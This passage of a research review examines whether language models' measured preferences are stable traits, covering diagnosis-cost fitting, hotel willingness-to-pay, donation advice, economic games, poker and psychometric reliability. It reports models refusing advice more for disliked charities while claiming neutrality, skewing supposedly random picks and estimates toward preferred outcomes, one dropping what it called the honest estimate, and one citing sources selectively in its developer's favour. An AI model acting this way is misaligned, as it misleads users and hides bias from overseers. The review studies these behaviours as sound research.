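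The expanded format can't separate these cases because it combines "it depends" and "I cannot decide" into a single option. A researcher could ask the model what its answer depends on and then supply that information. If the model then chooses, and changes its choice when the relevant fact changes, it has a conditional preference.

A model that doesn't choose between two options may be indifferent, unable to compare them, or trained not to take sides. Slightly improving one option helps to identify indifference. Someone who is exactly indifferent between two jobs will take whichever comes with an extra $100. Someone who can't compare a career in law with one in music will probably remain undecided even with the extra $100, so her preferences are incomplete. A model trained not to take sides might also remain undecided. But if it has a hidden preference, it should choose the same option under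 many wordings when neutral answers aren't allowed, whereas a model that can't compare the options is more likely to be swayed by the wording.

### Costs inferred from medical decisions

A ranking of values doesn't show how much of one value a model would give up for another. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, estimated such trade-offs from medical diagnoses. They gave DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5, at two levels of reasoning, descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two childhood conditions. In separate prompts, they asked for the probability of illness and for a decision to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer.

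Suppose a false alarm carries a penalty of 1, a missed illness 4 and deferring 0.5. If the probability of illness is p, ruling it out has an expected penalty of 4p, and diagnosing it has an expected penalty of 1 − p. The model should then rule out the illness when p is below 12.5%, defer between 12.5% and 50%, and diagnose it above 50%. The researchers looked for the penalties that best explained each model's decisions, given the probabilities it had stated. They also asked each model which penalties it would use. The table shows how many of its decisions each set of penalties explained.

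| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

All the models tended to exaggerate how much more a missed illness counted than a false alarm. The fitted costs have an advantage in this comparison because the researchers chose them to match the same decisions. But the researchers could adjust only two cost ratios, so this advantage is unlikely to explain gaps as large as GPT-5's.

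Frequent deferral is a more serious problem. In some set-ups, the models deferred almost every time. A fitted penalty for deferring that is close to zero would explain all those decisions without showing how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm. A model counted as deferring if it answered "No" when asked whether it could make a decision. That answer is closer to a statement about confidence than to a doctor's decision to order another test, which takes time and money.

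The fitted costs also changed when the prompt included the model's own probability estimate. The estimate added no information about the patient, so a chooser with fixed costs should have had no reason to change its decisions. But the models deferred less, which raised the fitted cost of deferring, and the fitted costs now explained between 85% and 100% of decisions. Models may simply be more likely to say that they can decide when the prompt contains a number.

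Even so, the original fitted costs helped predict how much decisions would improve when the researchers told the models which costs to use, with a correlation of 0.56 between predicted and actual improvement. When the researchers supplied accurate probabilities instead, the correlation was −0.26, apparently because the probabilities had also changed the costs.

### What a model would pay for a hotel room

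In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to express preferences in money. They told three models that a user relied on them for all decisions, and had them choose between two hotel rooms 240 times. The rooms cost HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night and differed in view, floor, cancellation terms and extras such as club access with breakfast and evening cocktails.

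From these choices, a statistical model estimates how much utility each feature adds and how much each extra dollar takes away. Dividing the first by the second gives the willingness to pay. For GPT-4o, club access adds 7.44 and each Hong Kong dollar subtracts about 0.005515, so club access is worth

7.44 / 0.005515 ≈ HK$1,349

In an earlier study of people, the corresponding figures were HK$437 for club access and HK$771 for a harbour view.

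| Willingness to pay, in HK$ | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 |
| Harbour view, rooms in reverse order | 193 | 365 | 241 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Club access, rooms in reverse order | 1,529 | 1,473 | 725 |
| Club access for a business traveller | 9,746 | 12,730 | 92,562 |
| Club access for a student on a budget | −190 | 160 | No estimate |

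The amount Llama and GPT-4o would pay for a view shifted greatly when the order of the rooms was reversed. Reversing the order changes nothing about either room, so these shifts are artifacts of the order. Gemini's estimates were much steadier. Several smaller models yielded no meaningful estimates, including one that always chose the first room.

Reusens and colleagues also found that removing the mention of breakfast and cocktails roughly halved the value of club access. A longer description of the view, which mentioned famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets, nearly doubled its value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models. The researchers warn that hotels could exploit this. Their warning is reasonable, but the longer descriptions also offered the guest more, so some of the increase could be a sensible response to a better room.

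The figures for the two travellers mostly reflect the instructions. Room prices differed by at most HK$1,600, so Gemini never agreed to pay an extra HK$92,562. The prompt said that the business traveller's company was paying for everything, and price affected Gemini's choices so little that the calculation divided by a number close to zero. The student wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, and Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, which left no trade-off to measure. Llama also nearly always took the cheaper room, so its negative figure, which suggests that it would pay to avoid the club, depends on a handful of choices.

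A model's own tendencies matter most when the user states no preferences. In that case, Llama's choices implied a willingness to pay over HK$1,200 more per night for a room with a guest smartphone, whichever room was listed first. People in the earlier study valued the phone at HK$164.

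## Whether measured preferences predict behaviour

Researchers can estimate how much a model would pay for a guest smartphone from its choices between hotel rooms. The estimate may predict the model's other choices between hotel rooms. If it reflects a lasting preference, it should also predict behaviour outside that task, such as how warmly the model describes the phone when a user asks for a review of the hotel. Psychologists call this predictive validity. Researchers have tested it by measuring what models prefer and then examining the advice the models give, the requests they refuse, how hard they work and how they play games.

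### Advice and refusals

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from two unnamed developers on their preferences among 72 possible donation recipients. Each model chose between the recipients in all 2,556 pairs, and separately ranked 36 of the recipients by preference. For every model, the ranking implied by its pairwise choices correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 with the ranking it gave directly.

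In new conversations, a simulated user asked the models which of two recipients to donate to. Rankings based on their advice correlated with the models' measured preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

The highest figures come from a test that nearly repeats the original question. The pairs and the scoring were identical, and only the wording changed, from what the model prefers to what the user should do. The models' advice agreed with their paired preferences slightly better than their direct rankings did. Dividing a sum of money is a better test because it requires a different kind of answer. In both cases, a model may only be reporting which charity it thinks does more good, but a donor can still use the score to predict what it will recommend.

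Models often declined to give this advice, and they refused more often when the recipients ranked low in their preferences. The researchers measured this by repeating each question until the model answered, up to 100 times, and counting the attempts. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.83. Three models also gave different reasons for refusing depending on the ranking. They claimed to be neutral in 27% to 30% of refusals that involved the least-liked quarter of recipients, but in only 1% or 2% of those that involved the most-liked quarter.

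### Answers that should ignore preferences

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's preferences affect its answers even when the user wants a random choice or an accurate estimate. Models first rated how much they liked 100 leisure activities. In separate conversations, a user asked the model to settle a disagreement among friends by picking one of two activities completely at random. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82.

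Some of the correlation between the models' ratings and their choices might arise because models have difficulty choosing randomly without help, so the researchers gave them a clock that showed the time to a millionth of a second. A model could choose randomly by deciding, before it checked the clock, that an even last digit meant the first activity. GPT-5.5 used the clock every time, but its correlation only fell to 0.53, because it often chose the rule after seeing the time. Claude Opus 4.7 did the same when choosing between climbing a mountain (rated 73 out of 100) and an evening at a nightclub (rated 20.5). In two runs it applied different rules to the clock, and both led to the mountain. When GPT-5.5 had a tool that flipped a coin instead, its correlation was only 0.14.

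This is better evidence than the donation advice that measured preferences predict behaviour, because the user had asked the model to leave preferences out. But the models may have been protecting the user. The activities they liked least tended to be risky, costly or controversial, and ratings of what would be good for the user correlated closely with the models' own preferences. The models' preferences usually explained the picks better than those ratings did, though not for Claude Opus 4.8 at one reasoning setting. Neither Opus model showed bias at its highest reasoning setting.

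In another experiment, a user asked for an accurate estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet. An estimate above a threshold would send a donation to a good cause, and a lower one would send it to a bad cause. Half of the prompts swapped the two causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimates should help the good cause half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%. In one run with Opus 4.6, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. The model's reasoning went from 54 million spots to 48 million, which it described as the honest answer, then to 41 million and finally to 36 million.

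Betley and colleagues had no earlier measurement of the models' preference for good causes and inferred it from the same estimates it was supposed to explain. The bias in those estimates was also at or near its highest when the only consequence was that the user and a friend would have to run 200 metres naked, so it may have more to do with sparing the user than with morality. The experiment does show that a consequence mentioned in passing can change a model's answer.

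A model can also express a preference by choosing what to tell the user. In one test, a user was considering leaving an interesting job for a better-paid one and asked for research on how much interesting work matters. In 50% of its answers, Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape dull jobs when the offer came from Anthropic, its developer, compared with 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The GPT models showed no comparable bias towards OpenAI. Users would find such a bias hard to notice because each answer looks reasonable by itself.

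### Working harder for a preferred outcome

People often show how much they want something by working for it. Slama and colleagues told five models that a user was in a competition and would donate the winnings to a named recipient. The models then answered 9,427 yes-or-no questions about short passages. Two models were more accurate when the recipient was one they preferred, two showed no significant difference, and one tended to be less accurate.

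For the model with the clearest effect, the correlation between preference and accuracy was 0.64, but the difference in accuracy was small. The model answered about 64 more questions correctly for its favourite recipient than for its least favourite, or one more in every 150 questions. The correlation was still high because each recipient's accuracy was averaged over thousands of questions, which reduced the noise enough for even a tiny difference to show. None of the models showed a significant difference on harder tasks involving web searches or computer security, but the researchers tested only ten recipients per model on these tasks and could have missed a small effect.

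In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman looked for the same effect in writing, where the quality of a model's work can vary more. They tested the seven models whose fitted utilities had predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese passages into English.

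Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The researchers compared texts the model wrote for an outcome in the top third of its ranking with texts it wrote for one in the bottom third. In one pair, the outcomes were saving 1,000 people and saving one. Three other models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcomes. The researchers used the same method to test three other changes to the prompt.

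| Change to the prompt | Essays | Grant summaries | Failure reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of low-ranked | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Added plea for maximum effort | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

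The table shows how often the judges preferred the text from the changed prompt, excluding ties. For preferred outcomes, the 95% confidence interval around the average ran from 48.7% to 53.6%, which is consistent with no effect or a small one. The judges declared more than half of the 8,400 pairs ties, so even at the top of the interval, they would choose the text from the changed prompt only about three more times in every 100 comparisons than they would choose the other text.

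A larger gap in utility between outcomes did not reliably lead to a larger difference in quality, so the outcomes do not seem to have been too similar to have an effect. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either.

The plea for effort shows that the models could write texts that the judges liked better. It worked partly because the models wrote more, about 17 extra words per essay and 66 per failure report, and the judges tended to favour longer texts. A separate model also rated the essays' arguments as deeper, even after an adjustment for length. The high-ranked outcomes increased neither length nor depth of argument.

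### Whether a promised donation is a fair test

An economist would expect someone to make an extra effort if

Δp × (u(outcome) − u(no outcome)) > cost of the effort

where Δp is the increase in the chance of winning. Effort costs people time and energy, so a better prize should make them work harder. A model may have no such cost. In that case, any outcome better than nothing justifies full effort, and the prospect of saving one person should produce the same essay as the prospect of saving 1,000. A tireless altruist would produce the result in the first row of the table. The same altruist would do worse when success funded something harmful, as the models did.

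If the models were tireless altruists, they should already have been doing their best on the ordinary prompt, but a plea for effort produced texts that easily beat the ordinary ones. Texts written for high-ranked outcomes were no better than the ordinary ones, winning 48.6% of comparisons. The altruist explanation can hold only if the models didn't realize that a better essay was possible, or took the ordinary request to mean that an ordinary essay would do.

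The models also may not have believed in the sponsor. This is less convincing as a complete explanation, because the bet in the giraffe experiment was at least as contrived and still changed the answers. The two experiments mostly used different models, but Kimi K2.5 took part in both. The bet biased its estimates, yet it wrote no better for outcomes it preferred. This may be because it's easier to move a number over a threshold than to work out how to improve an essay.

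Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful could also keep their preferences from affecting the quality of their work. A professional translator may much prefer a children's charity to a tobacco company and still translate equally well for both. They also consider that the preferences may be shallow associations, strong enough to produce a consistent ranking but too weak to affect anything else. The difference matters for safety because a preference that training has suppressed could reappear when the training is weaker or the situation less clear.

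The writing competition is a fair test of whether a fitted utility works as an incentive. Some worries about AI depend on this, including the fear that models might deliberately do poor work for causes they dislike. But the competition is a poor test of whether the ranking reflects a preference at all, as the translator example shows. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. That is too reassuring if it extends to advice, because a model can steer a user's donations without working any harder.

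In one small experiment, Betley and colleagues told models to send bitcoin to various recipients with a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts before the model gave up. Models tried more times for recipients they liked more, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With about 15 recipients, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so only Claude's result is clear. Unlike the essay prompts, the bitcoin prompts let the model decide when it had done enough.

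### Preferences in games with another player

A move in a game can be a poor guide to what a player wants, because it also depends on how far ahead the player looks and on mistakes. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these influences in three open models. The models played three games of one to five rounds, choosing a number from 0 to 10 in each round:

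- In the public goods game, the number is a contribution that costs the contributor money but increases the total for both players.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose money unless their joint contributions reach a threshold.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, both players draw on a shared stock that can collapse.

The other player was a program, and the prompt disclosed its rule, so the models didn't have to guess what it would do. The moves also had consequences for the environment, which the game reported separately from the money. Apart from a scale factor, the researchers assumed the utility function

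U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

where X is the model's money, Y the other player's money and E the environmental outcome. The weights m, q and e measure concern for money, equality and the environment. The altruism parameter a is the share of the weight on money that goes to the other player.

Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.4 tokens to that player and gives 0.8 to the other, so contributing a token costs 0.6 on net. A player who cares only about how much money each of them gets, with weight a on the other player's money and 1 − a on their own, should contribute if 0.8a is greater than 0.6(1 − a), which means an a above about 0.43.

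If the other player copies the model's previous move, a token contributed in one round brings back 0.8 in the next, which is more than the model loses by contributing it. A selfish player who plans ahead will therefore contribute in every round except the last. A selfish player who considers only the current round will never contribute, and a sufficiently altruistic player will contribute even in the last round. Moves across several rounds can therefore distinguish selfishness from short-sightedness, although a single refusal to contribute could result from either.

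To allow for imperfect decisions, the researchers gave each move the probability

P(move) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_plan(move) + ωP_now(move)] + ε/11

P_plan takes later rounds into account, with a discount that the researchers also estimated, and P_now ignores them. Both give better moves a higher probability, using the same kind of formula that turns token scores into probabilities, and both allow for a habit of repeating or avoiding the previous move. ω is the share of decisions that ignore later rounds, and ε is the share made at random, with all 11 possible moves equally likely. The researchers estimated the preferences and these tendencies together. They also ran some scenarios ten times, because differences between moves in an identical situation help to show how much noise there is.

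### Generous in surveys, selfish in games

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 elicitation tasks, such as dividing money with another person or paying to protect the environment. Without any instructions about what to value, all three models gave the other person's money about as much weight as their own (a near 0.5). In every game, they gave it almost no weight (a near zero). They also gave the environment less weight in the games than in the elicitation tasks.

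In the final round there is no future to consider, yet the models still earned more for themselves than their answers to the elicitation tasks predicted, so limited planning can't explain the gap. The models may have seen dividing money with a stranger as a test of generosity and the game with tokens and rounds as something to win. The researchers used only one description of each game, so they can't tell how much of the gap comes from having another player and how much from the wording.

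The elicitation tasks were better at ranking how altruistic models were under different instructions. The researchers wrote 24 personas, including one that cares only about its own money and one that cares only about the environment. For two of the three models, personas that were more altruistic in the elicitation tasks were usually also more altruistic in the games. The tasks can therefore give an inaccurate measure of how generous a model is by default and still show which of two personas is more generous. But these instructions were deliberately extreme, so differences between ordinary models would probably be harder to detect.

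Behaviour in one game was a better guide to behaviour in another, especially for the weights on money and the environment. The researchers used the preferences and decision habits estimated in one game to predict moves in the others. These predictions were correct about as often as, or more often than, predictions for an ideal player who followed the persona's instructions perfectly. Yamin and colleagues found a similar result for diagnoses, where costs fitted to a model's decisions explained those decisions better than the costs it reported.

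However, the games share a format, with ten tokens per round and the same types of outcome. The researchers carried over decision habits along with the preferences, so some of the success may come from a shared way of playing rather than shared values. The estimates also varied between games. Personas told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.42 in the common-pool resource dilemma.

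### Styles of play in poker

Poker gives a model many chances to take or avoid risks. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models play Texas Hold'em, each first against five copies of itself. They measured how often each model chose to enter a hand and how often it raised the bet before the shared cards appeared. GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered between 18% and 23%. These differences were larger than the variation between a model's own sessions.

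All six models then played at one table. Four played much as before, while GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini, the most cautious, became even more cautious. A model's style against one group of opponents therefore helped predict its style against another.

The models differed more when the researchers raised the big blind, a bet that players take turns to make before seeing their cards, from 10 chips to 200 while keeping everyone's starting chips at 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered far fewer hands, GPT-5.4 mainly raised less, and Gemini hardly changed. Rong and colleagues treat such reductions as adaptation to risk. But folding the big blind now loses a fifth of a player's starting chips, so entering fewer hands isn't clearly the safer strategy.

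These results are good evidence of a stable poker style and weaker evidence of a general attitude to risk. A model may enter many hands because it overestimates its chance of winning with weak cards, rather than because it accepts more risk. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask each model to estimate its chance of winning before it bets, then test whether its lottery score predicts how boldly it plays at a given estimate.

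### When preferences influence what a model does

Measured preferences predicted advice well, refusals fairly well and the quality of work hardly at all. In games, the results depended on where the researchers had measured the preferences. The type of behaviour can't fully explain these differences, because refusals followed preferences in one setting but not consistently in another. When Slama and colleagues asked for donation advice, all five models refused more often for less-preferred recipients. When the recipient would benefit from correct answers to reading questions, one model showed the same pattern, one refused more often for more-preferred recipients, one showed no significant pattern and two never refused.

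Models may act on their preferences mainly when a request leaves something open, which would explain most of these results. A user who asks where to donate hasn't said what makes a recipient good, so the model has to choose a standard. Similarly, many estimates of giraffe spots are defensible, and a user who tells the model to send money hasn't specified how often to retry. Preferences have less room to affect a reading question, which has a correct answer, or an essay competition, which calls for the best essay regardless of who benefits. The score in a game may also give the model an aim, which would explain why models that shared generously in the elicitation tasks played for themselves.

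Similarity between tasks could explain some of the same findings. Asking which charity a model prefers is very close to asking which one it recommends, and one game of tokens resembles another. Similarity doesn't explain the giraffe estimates, because that task looks nothing like a question about values, but the researchers didn't measure the preference separately in that experiment.

A change to the writing competition could test the first explanation. The model would judge two essays instead of writing them. Other judges would have rated the two as equally good, and a different outcome would follow depending on which one won. If preferences decide between otherwise equal options, the model should favour the essay linked to the outcome it ranks higher, even though the same outcome didn't make it write better. This bias should shrink as the difference in quality between the essays grows.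 If the model showed no bias even between equal essays, its ranking of outcomes would look much more like a product of the forced-choice questions.

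## What consistency would justify calling a preference a trait

A trait is a lasting disposition that differs between agents and appears across many situations. If we call a friend cautious, for example, we expect her to be careful with money, on a mountain and in an argument, next year as well as today. Researchers sometimes call a model risk averse or altruistic after testing it in only one situation. Psychologists have studied how to tell whether a test score reflects a trait for about a century, and most of their methods also apply to models.

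### Five tests

Reliability is the least demanding test. A researcher repeats the questions and checks whether the models get similar scores and rank in the same order. If they don't, the scores are mostly noise. Models often pass this test. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing too readily, and put each one to 25 models 30 times. Based on the answers, the questions formed five groups, covering tendencies such as guardedness and verbosity, and each group had a reliability of at least 0.93.

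A score should also stay consistent under changes that give the model no reason to choose differently, such as reordering the options or changing their letters. It fails if such a change alters how the models rank or moves one from risk averse to risk seeking. Before seeing the results, the researcher has to decide which changes are irrelevant. Otherwise, she can explain away any awkward shift as a sensible response to the change.

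Convergent validity requires different tasks to agree. Guala (2000), in *Artefacts in experimental economics*, calls the reasoning a "no-miracle" argument. If techniques based on different theories all give the same result, it would be a strange coincidence if each had produced it as an artifact. The argument is weaker when the techniques are less independent, so agreement between two lottery lists is weak evidence. A preference fails this test if different tasks produce unrelated rankings of the models. Contreras found this when asking about the same behaviours in plain statements and in short scenarios. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.07.

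Distinctness means that the score measures something other than skill, writing style or another trait. A risk score fails if it correlates with a mathematics test as strongly as with other risk tasks, because it may only show which models calculate average payoffs. In one of two such checks on written advice, Fish and colleagues had a model reduce each reply to a bare recommendation, such as quitting a job or keeping it, to remove the effect of bold-sounding prose. The new ranking of the 29 models had a correlation of 0.89 with the original, so style explains little of the difference between models.

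The researchers also tested whether models were giving riskier advice to people who were more willing to take risks. When the person who wrote a dilemma scored one point higher on the DOSPERT risk survey, models recommended the riskier option 3.2 percentage points more often, which was not statistically significant. A model's own score had an effect of 5.1 points. The researchers conclude that they could detect no influence of the writer. But the 95% confidence interval for the writer's effect runs from about −1.5 to 8 points, so it could be as large as the model's.

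Predictive validity is the hardest test. The score has to predict behaviour outside the task that produced it, and do so better than a forecast made without it. Contreras had 151 people rate 25 models' replies to ordinary requests. On average, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated with these ratings at only 0.09. Noise in the ratings can't explain this, because they were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be chance.

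Whether a model's self-description appears valid also depends on who judges the model. For responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to the user, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. A study that relied on language models as judges would have accepted these self-descriptions as valid.

The forecast also has to hold across conversations. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes in a specific task and then gave them the task. When both happened in one conversation, the average correlation between answers and behaviour was 0.40 across tests of risk taking, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to other people's opinions). In separate conversations, the correlation disappeared for most models. It collapsed for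 sycophancy but remained for honesty and for a fourth behaviour, implicit bias. A model that can still read its own answers may act on them without having any lasting disposition. These correlations compare different settings of the same model, so they don't show that the questions can distinguish between models.

### Why repetition cannot replace new tasks

Generalizability theory, a method that psychologists use to separate the sources of error in test scores, puts a number on how far a score extends beyond one task. Suppose that a group of models completes several risk tasks. Three things can affect their order. Some models may be bolder than others in every task. A model may be bold in one task and cautious in another, compared with the rest, which statisticians call a model-by-task interaction. The remainder is noise. The coefficient for ranking the models is

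coefficient = V(model) / [V(model) + V(interaction)/t + V(noise)/(t × r)]

where V is the variance from each source, t is the number of tasks and r is how often each model repeats each task. The closer the coefficient is to 1, the more likely it is that other tasks of the same general kind would give the same ranking. With invented variances of 0.04 for models, 0.06 for the interaction and 0.02 for noise, the results are:

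| Design | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One task, once | 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.06 + 0.02) | 0.33 |
| One task, ten times | 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.06 + 0.002) | 0.39 |
| One task, endlessly | 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.06) | 0.40 |
| Four tasks, once each | 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.015 + 0.005) | 0.67 |
| Eight tasks, once each | 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0075 + 0.0025) | 0.80 |

Repeating a question reduces noise but does not remove an elicitation artifact. If a model looks cautious because of how a lottery list is laid out, it will look just as cautious the hundredth time. A few answers to different tasks are therefore better evidence of a trait than many answers to the same task. The same problem arises in testing people. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a person's score on a performance test depends so heavily on which tasks they are given that a dependable score requires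 many tasks.

The same variances give a much higher coefficient for a narrower claim. If a researcher only wants to rank models on one task, the interaction is part of what she wants to measure. The coefficient is then (0.04 + 0.06)/0.12, or 0.83, and ten repetitions raise it to 0.98. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) makes this point about language models that grade texts, where agreement between runs generalizes only to the same prompt and model.

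Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a gap of this kind in tests of AI agents. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. The coefficients were 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking complete systems and 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models inside them. Adding unlimited tasks of the same sort would have raised the coefficients for models by at most about 0.10. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected coefficient from 0.44 to 0.75.

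We can make a similar calculation for risk from the scores that Fish and colleagues published. If we put DOSPERT, the large lotteries, written advice and rated advice on a common scale, the average correlation between pairs of tasks estimates the coefficient for one task. It is about 0.20, which gives 4 × 0.20/(1 + 3 × 0.20), or 0.50, for the four together. Without the lotteries, the average correlation is 0.53 and the coefficient for the remaining three tasks is 0.77. This suggests a narrower trait of boldness in advice and self-description. But dropping the task that correlates least with the others after seeing the scores will nearly always improve the coefficient, so only new tasks and new models could confirm the narrower trait.

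A high coefficient doesn't mean the average will accurately predict single choices. In the invented example, the average of four tasks has a coefficient of 0.67, but the correlation between that average and a fifth task is only √(0.67 × 0.33), or 0.47. A firm that wants to know how a model will behave in one job may do better to test it in that job.

The formula also leaves out anything that makes every model look more cautious, because the order stays the same. That is fine for claiming that one model is more cautious than another. But "risk averse" describes a model's level of caution, and a task that lowers every score could make the label wrong for all of them. Researchers account for this by adding the variance between the tasks' average scores, divided by t, to the denominator. If that variance is 0.05, the coefficient falls from 0.33 to 0.24 for one task and from 0.67 to 0.55 for four.

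Coefficients estimated from only a few models are too imprecise to be of much use. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.25 for a combined safety score, but with only five models, the confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.88. A low coefficient can also mean that the models are alike. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports 0.60 for one safety measure, which is low because nearly every model scored close to the maximum. If all models were equally cautious, caution would not distinguish them, but it would still be worth knowing about.

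### Cautious here, bold there

Claude Opus 5 was bolder than most models in surveys but more cautious than most in lotteries. The variance formula counts this pattern as error. Mischel and Shoda (1995) argue in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* that such a pattern can be part of a person's personality.

Their main evidence comes from a summer camp, where researchers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each. They recorded how each child behaved in five situations, including teasing by another child, a warning from an adult and praise, and compared the child with the camp's average in each. One child was much more verbally aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when another child made a friendly approach. To see whether such profiles lasted, the researchers drew up a second one for every child from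 separate occasions. The average correlation between the two was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. If the variation within each profile were only noise, these averages should have been close to zero.

There is a good case for calling a pattern of this kind a trait, because it can last, differ between models and help predict what they do. But any set of scores forms some pattern, so the pattern also has to recur in new tasks of the same kinds. Claude Opus 5 passes a small version of this test in the data from Fish and colleagues, where it had the highest score on the second survey and tied for second most cautious in the small lotteries. In those lotteries, though, it valued a chance of $10 only 26 cents less on average than the models that maximized the average payoff did.

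The lotteries were about money and also asked for advice, so it is also unclear which of these the pattern depends on. "Cautious with money" and "cautious when advising others" fit the scores equally well, but only the second implies that Claude would be cautious when advising a user considering a rafting trip.

Mischel and Shoda's method also removes changes that everyone shares, such as being more cheerful at parties than at funerals. All five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested shifted towards the Global South when they wrote a vlog. This shared shift is evidence about vlogs, and perhaps about language models in general, but not about the character of any one model.

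A model can follow a stable rule without having the preference its choices suggest. If it always takes whichever portfolio comes first, its choices are perfectly consistent, but nobody would call that a preference about investments. Irrelevant conditions can affect people's behavior too. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Some philosophers, known as situationists, conclude from such results that character traits explain little. A consistent pattern of choices should therefore count as a trait only if any condition it depends on could matter to the choice, such as the size of the stakes. The name of the trait should include that condition, so a model that avoids risk only when the stakes are large is better described as "cautious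 with large sums" than as "risk averse".

### What has the trait

A claim about a model could refer to its weights (the numbers learned during training), the assistant character it plays by default, or the model together with a particular prompt.

A trait of the weights should appear whatever character the prompt specifies. A model that can convincingly play both a reckless trader and a nervous pensioner has no risk preference in its weights. It might still have a subtler tendency there, such as drifting back to caution in every role.

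Most users meet the default character, and Fish and colleagues set out to measure it. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) treats each model as one individual, as most such studies do, which makes most sense for the default character. To test a claim about this character, a researcher varies the neutral instructions and leaves out role-play. Fish and colleagues tried three wordings and up to three levels of reasoning. DOSPERT predicted which advice a model preferred in all these conditions, but it no longer clearly predicted the advice the model wrote at the lowest level of reasoning. A claim about the default character should therefore specify how much the model reasons.

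A bank that runs a chatbot cares how the model behaves with the bank's prompt. If customers get cautious advice, it makes little difference to the bank whether the caution comes from training or from its own instructions. Hardy and colleagues make the same distinction for agents. How well a model works with a particular scaffold is useful to someone buying the whole system, but it is a source of error for someone comparing models. The bank can no longer rely on its result once somebody edits the prompt. It also can't check the system by asking it to describe itself, because Kocielnik and colleagues found that personas made self-descriptions more consistent across conversations but did not make behaviour match them.

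### Inner causes and successful predictions

None of the five tests measures a model's internal workings. Whether that matters depends on what a preference is. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2015) describe behaviourism as the view that preferences are only redescriptions of behaviour, and mentalism as the view that preferences are as real as electrons. They defend mentalism because they think it fits the best scientific practice.

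Guala's *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019) takes a position between behavioural and mental accounts. It treats a preference as a disposition that depends on beliefs and that different mechanisms can produce, just as a thermostat may contain a metal strip or a chip. Vredenburgh's *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (2023) argues that preferences defined by behaviour can causally explain choices when different mechanisms can produce the same preference. If this is right, researchers can explain a model's choices by a preference without first finding the same pattern of activity in every model.

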